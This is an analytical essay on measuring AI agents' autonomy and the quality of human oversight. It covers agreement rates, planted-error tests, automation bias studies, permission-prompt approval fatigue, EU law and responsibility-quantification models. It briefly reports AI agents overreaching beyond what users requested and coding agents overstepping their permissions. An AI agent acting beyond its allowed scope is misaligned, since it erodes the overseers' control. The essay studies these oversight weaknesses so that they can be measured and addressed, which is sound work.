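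Alonso and colleagues' executive messages ratio does better. It falls as a larger share of the messages an agent receives require an action. If Ben and Chloe each also send 20 messages that require no action, the agent's ratio is 1 − 10/30 = 0.67 with Ben and 1 − 1/21 = 0.95 with Chloe. But if Ben put all ten instructions into one message, the agent's ratio with him would also be 0.95.

A better method is to link each of the agent's edits to the messages that came before it and check whether anyone had specified that change. The share of unspecified edits is 0% with Ben, however he divides up his messages, and 100% with Chloe. This method takes more work because someone has to judge how much each instruction left open. For example, "Shorten the headline to six words" specifies the length but lets the agent choose the words. Logs as detailed as Ju and Aral's would make this analysis possible.

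Ju and Aral assigned partners at random, so they can attribute the differences in editing, messages and delegation to the kind of partner. They did not randomize how much people delegated. Teams that delegated more to the agent produced better text, though not better images, and their ads were more alike. Delegation could have caused these differences, but people who delegate a lot may also differ from others in what they ask for or how much they care about the result.

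Ju and Aral recruited the participants online, and the evidence about roles comes from the online sessions. Colleagues who work with the same agent for months may well settle into a different pattern. The field experiment tested how well the finished ads worked with the public by running them on the social network X, where they got about 4.9 million views.

### Can perceived autonomy replace measured autonomy?

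Logs take time to analyse, and many organisations won't have them. It would be much easier to ask people how autonomous each team member seems.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) examined people and machines working as equals in one of the four studies about a bank in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. Participants read about a two-member team that had made a mistake in processing loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants. The team was either two employees or one employee and an AI system. Participants then divided responsibility between the members on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant equal shares and higher numbers meant more responsibility for the employee in question. In some versions, participants imagined being that employee.

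| Study and point of view | Participants in the study | Employee's responsibility with an AI partner | Employee's responsibility with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: oneself | 302 | 48 | 41 |
| 2: someone else, serious harm | 602 | 66 | 51 |
| 2: someone else, minor harm | 602 | 65 | 54 |
| 3: oneself | 296 | 59 | 48 |
| 4: someone else | 601 | 64 | 55 |
| 4: oneself | 601 | 56 | 45 |

The employee got more of the responsibility with an AI partner than with a human one in every comparison. In the first study, participants accepted only about half of it with an AI partner and less than half with a human colleague, so the result is better explained by people's reluctance to blame the AI system than by a wish to take most of the blame themselves.

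In the second study, participants also used six similar scales to compare how autonomous the two members were. The employee's average rating was about 71 with an AI partner and 53 with a human one. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people held the employee more responsible because they saw the AI system as less free to act.

Having an AI partner raised the employee's perceived autonomy by 17.62 points, and each point of perceived autonomy went with 0.30 points more responsibility. Multiplying these gives an estimated effect through perceived autonomy of about 5.3 points, or 44% of the total 12.15-point difference in responsibility. The remaining 56% must have other causes. Participants answered the responsibility questions first, so some may have chosen autonomy ratings that justified the blame they had just assigned.

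The most important detail for a rater is that the AI system and the human colleague were given the same tasks. Nothing in the descriptions indicated that the AI system had less discretion, yet participants rated the two members' autonomy very differently. They must have relied on what they expected of AI systems in general. Those expectations may be reasonable for most banks, but a rating should describe the particular team, even if its agents have far more freedom than usual.

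People who work with an agent every day may well judge it more accurately than these participants, who had no team to observe, but experience doesn't guarantee it. Agbeyibor (2024), in *Joint ISR Collab with Autonomous Pilots*, studied people who worked as a reconnaissance crew with an autonomous pilot. The crew disliked a version in which the pilot could reject their input, and complained that it didn't explain its decisions. They clearly preferred a version in which the pilot kept the aircraft out of range of enemy weapons, and they appreciated that they kept full authority over navigation.

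If a machine pilot always avoids enemy weapons, even when the crew wants to fly within their range, the crew doesn't have full authority over navigation. People may not notice or mind this limit as long as they never want to do what it forbids. They would then report complete control even though the machine can overrule them.

Another problem with the scales in the loan studies is that one member can gain autonomy only if the other loses it. In A, the inspector decides how to inspect and the agents decide whether to pay, so each scores 1 for its own goal on Barber and Martin's scale. A scale that divides autonomy between them would give both 50, and it would also give both 50 if the insurer dictated every step and neither had any autonomy. A rater who asks people about autonomy should therefore ask about each member separately, and about one decision at a time.

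Workers may also disagree about what they want from an agent. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534, of whom 802 answered questions about AI. The employees disagreed about whether AI should take the initiative or own the outcomes of its work. Such opinions about how AI should behave could easily affect how people rate its actual behaviour. Someone who thinks an agent should only follow instructions may see one unrequested edit as a sign of great autonomy, while a colleague may barely notice it.

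A rater could test whether perceptions track authority by changing a single right. Suppose the insurer in A gave the inspector the power to cancel payments and told everyone about it. The agents' authority would fall, even if the inspector never cancelled a payment. If the inspector and the interviewer still gave the agents the same autonomy ratings, those ratings would be measuring something other than authority.

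Perceived autonomy can still be worth recording because it may affect who is blamed. If managers judge A as the participants judged the loan team, they will hold the inspector or the interviewer partly responsible for wrong payments that neither could have changed. The effect might be smaller where the rules are clear, since the loan studies deliberately left unclear which member caused the mistake. An insurer could check this by asking its managers who is to blame for a wrong payment and comparing their answers with the list of who had the right to stop it.

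## Telling real human approval from routine deference

The approver in arrangement B accepts 98% of the agents' recommendations, whether out of deference or because careful reading turns up little to correct. The agreement rate can't show which, since it depends on the quality of the agents as well as on the person's attention:

reversal rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Here *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of the wrong ones that the person corrects, and *f* is the share of the right ones that the person reverses. A reversal rate of 2% could mean that the agents are wrong 2% of the time and the person catches every error, or that the agents are wrong 20% of the time and the person catches one error in ten. Someone who reversed every fiftieth recommendation without opening the file would also have a reversal rate of 2%.

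If a person never looks at the claims, *c* and *f* are equal, because whether a recommendation is right doesn't affect their decision. Careful review makes *c* much higher than *f*.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of routine deference. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an AI model that decides whether OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may act outside its restricted workspace. The model approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of real traffic, more than the approver in B, but refused 90.3% of artificial requests in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. This reviewer was a machine and the two figures come from different sets of requests, but we would not describe a person with the same record as routinely deferring.

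### Planted errors

An insurer usually doesn't know which of its agents' recommendations are wrong, so it can't calculate *c* from its ordinary records. But it can insert some recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many the person corrects. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls these planted errors canaries and recommends them as direct evidence of whether a reviewer's judgement has declined.

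Suppose the insurer mixes 50 planted errors into the queue over several weeks and stops any payment that results from them. The approver in B corrects 5 and the reviewer in C corrects 40, so *c* is 10% in B and 80% in C. With only 50 errors, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 4% to 21% for B and 67% to 89% for C, but they do not overlap. The agreement rates, 98% in B and 88% in C, did not show such a large difference.

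The catch rates also help interpret the ordinary reversals. Suppose 100 of the agents' 1,000 real recommendations are wrong, and real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. The approver in B would then correct about 10 of the 100 errors. Since this person made 20 reversals, the other 10 or so must have overturned correct recommendations.

| | B: nominal approver | C: active reviewer |
|---|---|---|
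| Wrong recommendations corrected | 10 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Right recommendations reversed | 10 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 100 | 60 |

In B, 100 decisions would be wrong with or without the approver. C does better overall, although its reviewer spoils four times as many good recommendations. An insurer that tested only with planted errors would not detect those spoiled recommendations, and would give a perfect score to someone who reversed everything. It should therefore also test the person on some recommendations it knows are right.

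If the insurer's planted errors are cruder than the agents' real mistakes, the person will seem better at catching errors than they are. If the planted errors are very frequent, the person may become more alert than usual. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which a manager could reuse for performance reviews. They add that a measure tends to stop working once people aim for it. For example, an approver whose bonus depended on catching planted errors would soon learn to recognize them.

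### The person's own answer

The approver in B may have read all 50 files and failed to see what was wrong, rather than deferring. To find out, the insurer could ask the approver to decide the same claims some weeks later without any recommendation.

If the approver now decides 45 of the 50 correctly, they get at least 40 claims right alone but wrong after seeing the agents' recommendation, which is strong evidence of deference. If they get only 25 right, no better than tossing a coin, they can't judge these claims, and following the agents may be their most sensible option. Warning this person to be more sceptical would help little without better evidence or training.

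*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) shows how much the unaided answer can matter. Eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI assistance, four weeks apart. The AI model displayed a wrong diagnosis in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched it in 93 of those 120. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI model, and in the other 12, a right diagnosis became a wrong one. The 78% match rate is therefore not a reliable measure of deference. Some of the pathologists may still have deferred in the 81 cases, but doing so didn't replace a right diagnosis with a wrong one.

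Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned this reasoning into a pair of measures that other researchers now use. The person first decides alone, then sees the AI system's advice, and then makes a final decision. The measures are:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
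- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and the ideal score is 1 on each. A person who always defers scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while someone who ignores all advice gets the reverse scores. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI system agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

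Suppose the approver in B decides 200 claims in this way and initially disagrees with the agents on 60. The agents are right about 40 of these, and the approver switches to their answer on 38, so relative AI reliance is 38/40 = 95%. The approver is right about the other 20 but keeps the original answer on only 3, so relative self-reliance is 3/20 = 15%. The final decisions match the agents' recommendations on 195 of the 200 claims, or 97.5%, although the approver's initial judgement matched them on only 140.

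Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%, so participants mostly trusted themselves too much. When the AI highlighted the words behind its prediction, relative AI reliance rose to about 39%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed.

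In one experiment, reliance counted as "appropriate" only if the person and the AI system together did better than either would alone, and neither group achieved this. A rater who used this definition would be measuring the team's performance. A reviewer could examine every claim independently and still fail the test if the agents were better at the job.

Asking for the person's own answer first also changes how they behave. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research, people are less likely to over-rely on AI recommendations if they have to decide before seeing them. An approver who normally sees the recommendation first will therefore probably seem more independent in the test than they are at work. Separate sessions, like those in the lung study, avoid this problem but take twice as long. An insurer could also make every approver decide first in their normal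 work, as a safeguard against over-reliance.

### Time, stakes and questions

Some signs of deference are visible in records that many organisations already keep. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, disagreement that declines over time, and reviewers who ask for no more information when more is at stake. None of these signs is conclusive:

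| Sign of deference | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter at a constant approval rate | The person has learned where to look |
| A long file takes no more time than a short one | The relevant evidence is always on the same page |
| Reversals become rarer | The agents have improved |
| The person asks for nothing extra on large claims | The files on large claims are already more complete |

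Time is most useful for identifying approvals that came too quickly for the person to have reviewed the work. Someone who approves a 40-page file after eight seconds can't have read it. An approval after ten minutes proves little, since the person may have been doing something else.

Equal reversal rates on large and small claims don't show whether an approver considers the stakes. Suppose the approver in B reverses 2 of 100 large claims and 18 of 900 small ones, which is 2% of each. The approver may be ignoring the amount of money involved, but if the agents were equally accurate on large and small claims, a reviewer who caught every error would also reverse equal shares. The insurer would learn more by planting the same kinds of errors in both groups. If a person catches 60% of the planted errors in large claims and 10% of those in small ones, they are concentrating on the claims that matter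 most, and a single average would not show this.

### Automation bias

Researchers study deference to machines under the name automation bias, which was first described in aviation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had people perform a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People without it monitored better than people with it, who made errors of omission, missing events that it didn't point out, and errors of commission, following its advice when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

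The approver in B could make an error of commission, such as paying for an undamaged roof because the agents recommended it, or an error of omission, such as missing a forged invoice because the agents' fraud screen didn't flag it. Planted errors should include both kinds, since someone who checks everything the agents mention may never look for what they left out.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that they attributed the effect to how people divide their attention, and found that people skip independent checks most when they have a lot to think about. If so, long review queues would contribute to deference as much as a reviewer's character does.

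Experience seems to reduce deference to wrong AI suggestions, but not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Since the radiologists didn't give an answer before seeing the suggestion, the experiment can't show how many of the difficult mammograms they would have misjudged anyway.

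Language models add fluent explanations to their advice, and people trained to evaluate that advice can still defer to it when it is wrong. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases each and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning. Those who received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, and the difference after statistical adjustment was 14 percentage points. If the other three cases were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was around 28 points.

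The trial compared good advice with bad advice, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) could address this because it recorded each physician's answer before they saw any advice. The 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each. They then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites medical sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

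The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. On Schemmer's measures, relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance was 64.6%, so the physicians neither followed CORA blindly nor ignored it.

The citations split these averages apart:

| | Physician thought a source supported CORA's answer | Physician thought no source did |
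|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted CORA's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians' reliance was discriminating overall, because automation bias would have pushed self-reliance towards zero. That standard seems generous, since the physicians gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong. The figures for wrong advice also rest on only 48 decisions. And because the physicians judged the sources themselves, believing CORA could have led them to judge its sources more favourably, rather than the reverse. Still, a rater should note what the agents show the approver along with each recommendation. If the agents in B began attaching a policy clause to every recommendation, the approver could become much more deferential even if the rules and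 the agents' accuracy stayed the same.

Other experiments found smaller effects, but the size depends heavily on the denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. They gave up a right judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, and time pressure didn't change that share. The 560 include all the assessments in which this error couldn't occur, because the advice was right or the expert was already wrong. The 7% is therefore not comparable with the 35% of right answers that Chanda's physicians gave up when CORA was wrong. An insurer could make its approvers look more independent by dividing such errors by all their decisions.

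The effort required to disagree also affects how often people defer. The International AI Safety Report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that supposedly came from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer wrong labels when correcting took extra work, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. In B, if approving takes one click and reversing requires a written justification, the insurer has made deference the easier option.

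### How often people approve what agents ask

AI agents that write software often have to ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Their developers can count the answers, so the best figures on approval in everyday work come from these agents.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with the approver in B, neither figure proves deference, and the increase doesn't prove that users became less careful. The agent may have improved, or users may have set up rules that allow some commands without a prompt.

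To test users' attention, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study and planted an error partway through each session, replacing one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command, close to the 10% that the approver in B caught. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

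These testers had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than people are with their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, because it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the command was clearly dangerous, and 13.6% is very low even allowing for some carelessness.

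The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of them probably reject a plan because they want something else, not because they found a mistake, but they at least seem to be reading it. So it would be wrong to rate a person as deferential in general. The approver in B might approve single claims without checking them but object strongly to a proposed change in how the agents handle all storm damage.

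In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described clicking through repeated approval prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes switched the prompts off. Participants were more willing to approve an action if it fitted what they had asked the agent to do. OpenAI has had similar experiences with Codex. Trębacz and colleagues report that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they are tired, lack the expertise, or both.

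Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a professional software background, who supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided on each action individually. Another left the decisions to an AI reviewer. A third set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

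The third group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who had to approve each action individually. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but mostly said yes when the agent asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

That result is weaker evidence of deference than approval of a planted dangerous command would be, because some people may have been happy with an action they hadn't requested. The three designs also differed in several ways at once. But the result illustrates a problem with counting approvals as human control. In a log, all 133 actions would appear as human decisions, even though the agent had proposed every one.

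### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents damages the abilities people need to oversee them. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". If they are right, a rating of B would go out of date even with the same agents, rules and approver.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can test an agent for everything it might do, so someone has to watch it while it works. This person has to follow a plan with many steps and judge each request as an expert would, while doing their own job. The agent produces more material than anyone can read, so people turn to shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. Meanwhile, they get less practice at the work. Mitchell and colleagues take this last point from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which observed that the better the automation is, the less prepared its operators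 are for the rare moments when they must take over.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate their systems on people's approval. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, developers who treat this approval as success will end up with agents whose output is easier to approve and harder to question.

Mitchell and colleagues reply to the view that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up, and point to people's own reports of losing concentration and skill.

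This view has more support than they allow. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who are often in a hurry, for tasks in which they had no stake. All four studies that didn't find the bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three studies did find it under those conditions, but their evidence was much weaker. In the lung study, too, following the AI model changed only 12 of 5,264 diagnoses from right to wrong. But the mammogram experiment and the trial in Pakistan tested doctors on medical cases and found large effects.

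Most of this evidence also doesn't measure wear over time. The medical experiments show how people respond to wrong advice on the day, not how months of it affect them. Anthropic's testers did get worse during a session, which fits the argument, but they already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, compared with about 95% later. Part of the decline could also reflect who reached the later prompts, since people who click quickly see more of them. The decline may also be ordinary tiredness that passes after a break. To find lasting damage, a researcher would have to test the same people without AI every few months and compare them with colleagues who don't use agents. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt Claude Code more often, which suggests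 that some of them redirect their attention instead of losing it.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they argue that people rarely study explanations closely, and that an explanation can be wrong or can anchor a person to the agent's answer. The experiments support them. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models helped less experienced physicians, but biased output removed much of the gain, and having the model lay out its reasoning didn't make up for the loss. CORA's citations made physicians more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

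Explanations still helped people a little in Schemmer's experiment, and *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which they reduced over-reliance when checking the AI system's answer was much easier than solving the task alone. In B, a photograph of the damaged roof would probably help the approver more than three paragraphs on why the agents believe the roof is damaged.

The third view is that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are well aligned, meaning they reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They add that training on people's preferences can't replace oversight if those people have stopped paying attention.

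A second AI system that approves actions is a more immediate alternative to the human approver. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks as a supplement to human review, but Anthropic's figures suggest that such a check can far outperform an inattentive person. It blocked 800 of the dangerous commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that it let through. The comparison may be different for attentive people. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped, the check missed 17%, and Anthropic called it arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

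Raters therefore cannot assume that fewer human approvals mean less control over the agents. If the insurer replaced the approver in B with an automatic check that caught 89% of the errors, the agents' autonomy would rise because no person would have authority over individual claims any more, but far fewer wrong payments would get through. If the insurer reported only how often a person signs off, the arrangement with the human approver would wrongly look better.

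### What European law counts as human involvement

Courts and regulators also have to decide when a person's approval is real. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

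An insurer could try to avoid the rule on solely automated decisions by having someone press "approve". Under guidelines the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automated results without actually influencing the outcome. The guidelines require human oversight to be meaningful, not just "a token gesture", and the reviewer must have both the authority and the competence to change the decision.

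The approver in B clearly has authority. A rater could test the approver's competence by having them decide claims unaided, and their actual influence by planting errors. Refusing an insurance claim probably affects people significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. In A, the insurer couldn't count the inspector or the interviewer as human involvement in the decision, since neither can change it. The insurer would need one of Article 22's exceptions, and under the contract exception it would need somebody else who can reopen a refused claim.

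In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice extended the rule to scores on which somebody else bases a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a negative assessment of a woman who then didn't get a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The EU court also reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the bank usually couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

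If an outside company ran the agents in B and sent its recommendations to the insurer, that company could be in SCHUFA's position. The court gave no percentage at which a customer draws strongly on a score. A percentage alone would raise the same problem as the agreement rate, since a bank that investigated every applicant thoroughly might also agree with a good score 98% of the time. The more sensible reading is that the score has to play a decisive part in the decision. To show that its recommendations don't play such a part, a company could use evidence that the approver often catches wrong ones.

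Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules leave largely open whether people can realistically do all this at each decision. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, similarly warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. In B, the approver has such a button for every claim but rarely uses it when it would matter.

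Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The listed areas include pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not claims for damaged roofs, so an insurer with a team like B would probably need to consider Article 22 of the GDPR but not Article 14.

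## Measuring how far the people change the result

A rater needs to measure influence and dependence as well as listing who has authority and counting reversals. Influence is how much the team's output changes when a member's contribution changes, and dependence is how much the team's success falls when a member is removed. Without these measures, a rater would miss much of what the inspector in arrangement A and the approver in arrangement B contribute.

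### The uncertainty that the agents leave

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate a person's influence on what an automated system does. Douer and Meyer call this influence responsibility in the causal sense, meaning the share of the output that comes from the person alone. This measure doesn't determine whether the person deserves blame.

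The calculation uses entropy, which in information theory measures how hard an outcome is to predict. If an outcome Z has several possible values, each with a probability *p*, then

H(Z) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where Σ means adding up over all the values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin with two heads has 0. In B, the insurer pays 692 of the 1,000 claims. Someone who had to guess the result of a claim would do best to say "paid" every time, and would still often be wrong. The entropy is 0.891.

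Guessing is much easier for someone who has seen the agents' recommendation, because the approver accepts 98% of recommendations to pay and 98% of recommendations to refuse. The entropy of a 98-to-2 chance is only 0.141. This is the conditional entropy, written H(Z | automation variables), which is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows what the automation did. Douer and Meyer attribute this remainder to the person:

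Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation variables) / H(Z).

| | B: nominal approver | C: active reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Final payments | 692 of 1,000 | 652 of 1,000 |
| Uncertainty about payment | 0.891 | 0.932 |
| Uncertainty left after seeing the recommendation | 0.141 | 0.529 |
| Resp(Z) | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The score runs from 0, when the automation variables completely determine the outcome, to 1, when they have no bearing on it. Because the score measures uncertainty, someone who reverses only 2% of recommendations gets 0.16. Knowing that 20 of 1,000 recommendations were overturned still leaves a fair amount of uncertainty about which ones.

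Both scores are upper limits because the table uses only the machine's recommendation, while Douer and Meyer's "automation variables" include everything the machine collected, worked out and chose. If the approver in B reversed exactly the 20 claims whose fraud scores were closest to the cut-off, anyone with the fraud scores could predict every reversal, and Resp(Z) would be 0. But a rater can't simply add every variable the agents produce. With enough variables, each of the 1,000 claims would have a unique combination, and the uncertainty would seem to vanish whatever the approver did.

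### What the model predicts

Douer and Meyer also use the measure to predict, before a system is built, how much a person will contribute. Their example is a weapon that classifies objects as targets or harmless, with a person who decides whether to fire. The person and the machine each receive an imperfect sign of what the object is. Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well each can tell targets from harmless objects. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average sign from a target and the average sign from a harmless object, so 0 means no ability to tell them apart.

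A rational person relies more on a better machine. In Douer and Meyer's calculations, the person's score drops below 20% once the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, and it is close to zero beyond three times. The score is around 50% when both are equally good, and higher when both are equally poor, because the machine's advice is then of little use and the person mostly ignores it. A low score in B could therefore mean that people are responding correctly to good agents.

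The score also rises when the person and the machine have different priorities. A person with a third of the machine's sensitivity normally scores under 10%, but scores 40–50% if the two have very different thresholds for calling something a target. An approver who worries about refusing honest claimants would have good reason to disagree often with agents the insurer had tuned to save money.

A weapon that fires only if a person authorises it can get the same score as one that fires unless a person stops it, even though policymakers treat the two as very different. This is because Douer and Meyer's ideal person makes the same decision either way. Real people may not, since the effort of disagreeing affects how often they disagree. An insurer that replaced required approval with a right of veto therefore shouldn't assume that the approver's influence would stay the same.

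### Tests with students

The model assumes a perfectly rational person who knows how accurate the machine is. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments at Tel Aviv University that tested how well the model describes real people. Students inspected products from an imaginary factory, each shown as a rectangle on a screen. Defective products tended to be taller, but their heights overlapped with those of good products. A red or green light showed how an automatic classifier had labelled each product, and the student made the final decision.

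The first experiment had 60 students. The researchers changed the overlap to make the task easy for half of them (d′ = 2.3) and hard for the rest (d′ = 1). Everyone worked with a good classifier (right 87% of the time) and a poor one (right 69%). In the second experiment, 30 students with the hard task used two good classifiers, one of which had a very low threshold and flagged 65% of the intact products as defective.

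| Student's task | Classifier | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% |
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Hard (second experiment) | Good | 12% | 43% |
| Hard (second experiment) | Good, with a very low threshold | 73% | 85% |

Across the six rows, predicted and measured scores have a high correlation of 0.98, but this only shows that they rise and fall together. Five of the six measured scores were higher than predicted, two of them by more than 30 points.

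Those two belong to students with the hard task and a good classifier that shared their threshold. They overestimated their own ability and overruled the light too often, which made the results worse. In both experiments, student and classifier together reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the classifier alone had 2.3, so the students would have done better by always obeying the light.

The students' average ratings of their own contribution closely followed the measured scores. However, their opinion of the classifier affected those ratings more than their actual contribution did.

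Outsiders may be worse at judging how much a person contributed. *Operator responsibility for outcomes* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2020) applied the model to a common fault in a dairy factory's control room, where the automation was far better than the operator, who should have followed it. The operator's calculated responsibility was 0, but managers and other observers assigned much more. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged cases in which a person told an AI system to hack bank accounts for profit, or the AI system told the person to do so. They saw the person as the greater cause in both cases. Like the studies of bank employees and their AI partners, these results are a reason not to replace the calculation with a survey of managers.

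### One event, or a changing person

An average over 1,000 claims doesn't explain what happened in a single one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) opens with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to a rogue trader in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. The paper proposes two measures for judging a person who ignores such a warning.

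The first measure is the person's share of the information behind the decision. In Douer and Meyer's numerical example, one case in five is a real problem. The system raises an alarm, which alone would make a problem 72% likely, while the person's observation alone would make it 1% likely. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. Douer and Meyer then measure how far this combined estimate is from each of the other two, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0.58 from the estimate based on the alarm and 0.16 from the one based on the person's observation. The person's share is the first distance divided by the sum of both, or about 79%.

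The second measure is how reasonable the action was, given everything the person knew. A problem was only 8% likely, so dismissing the alarm had by far the better expected result. The person therefore gets the full score of 1, even though there turned out to be a problem.

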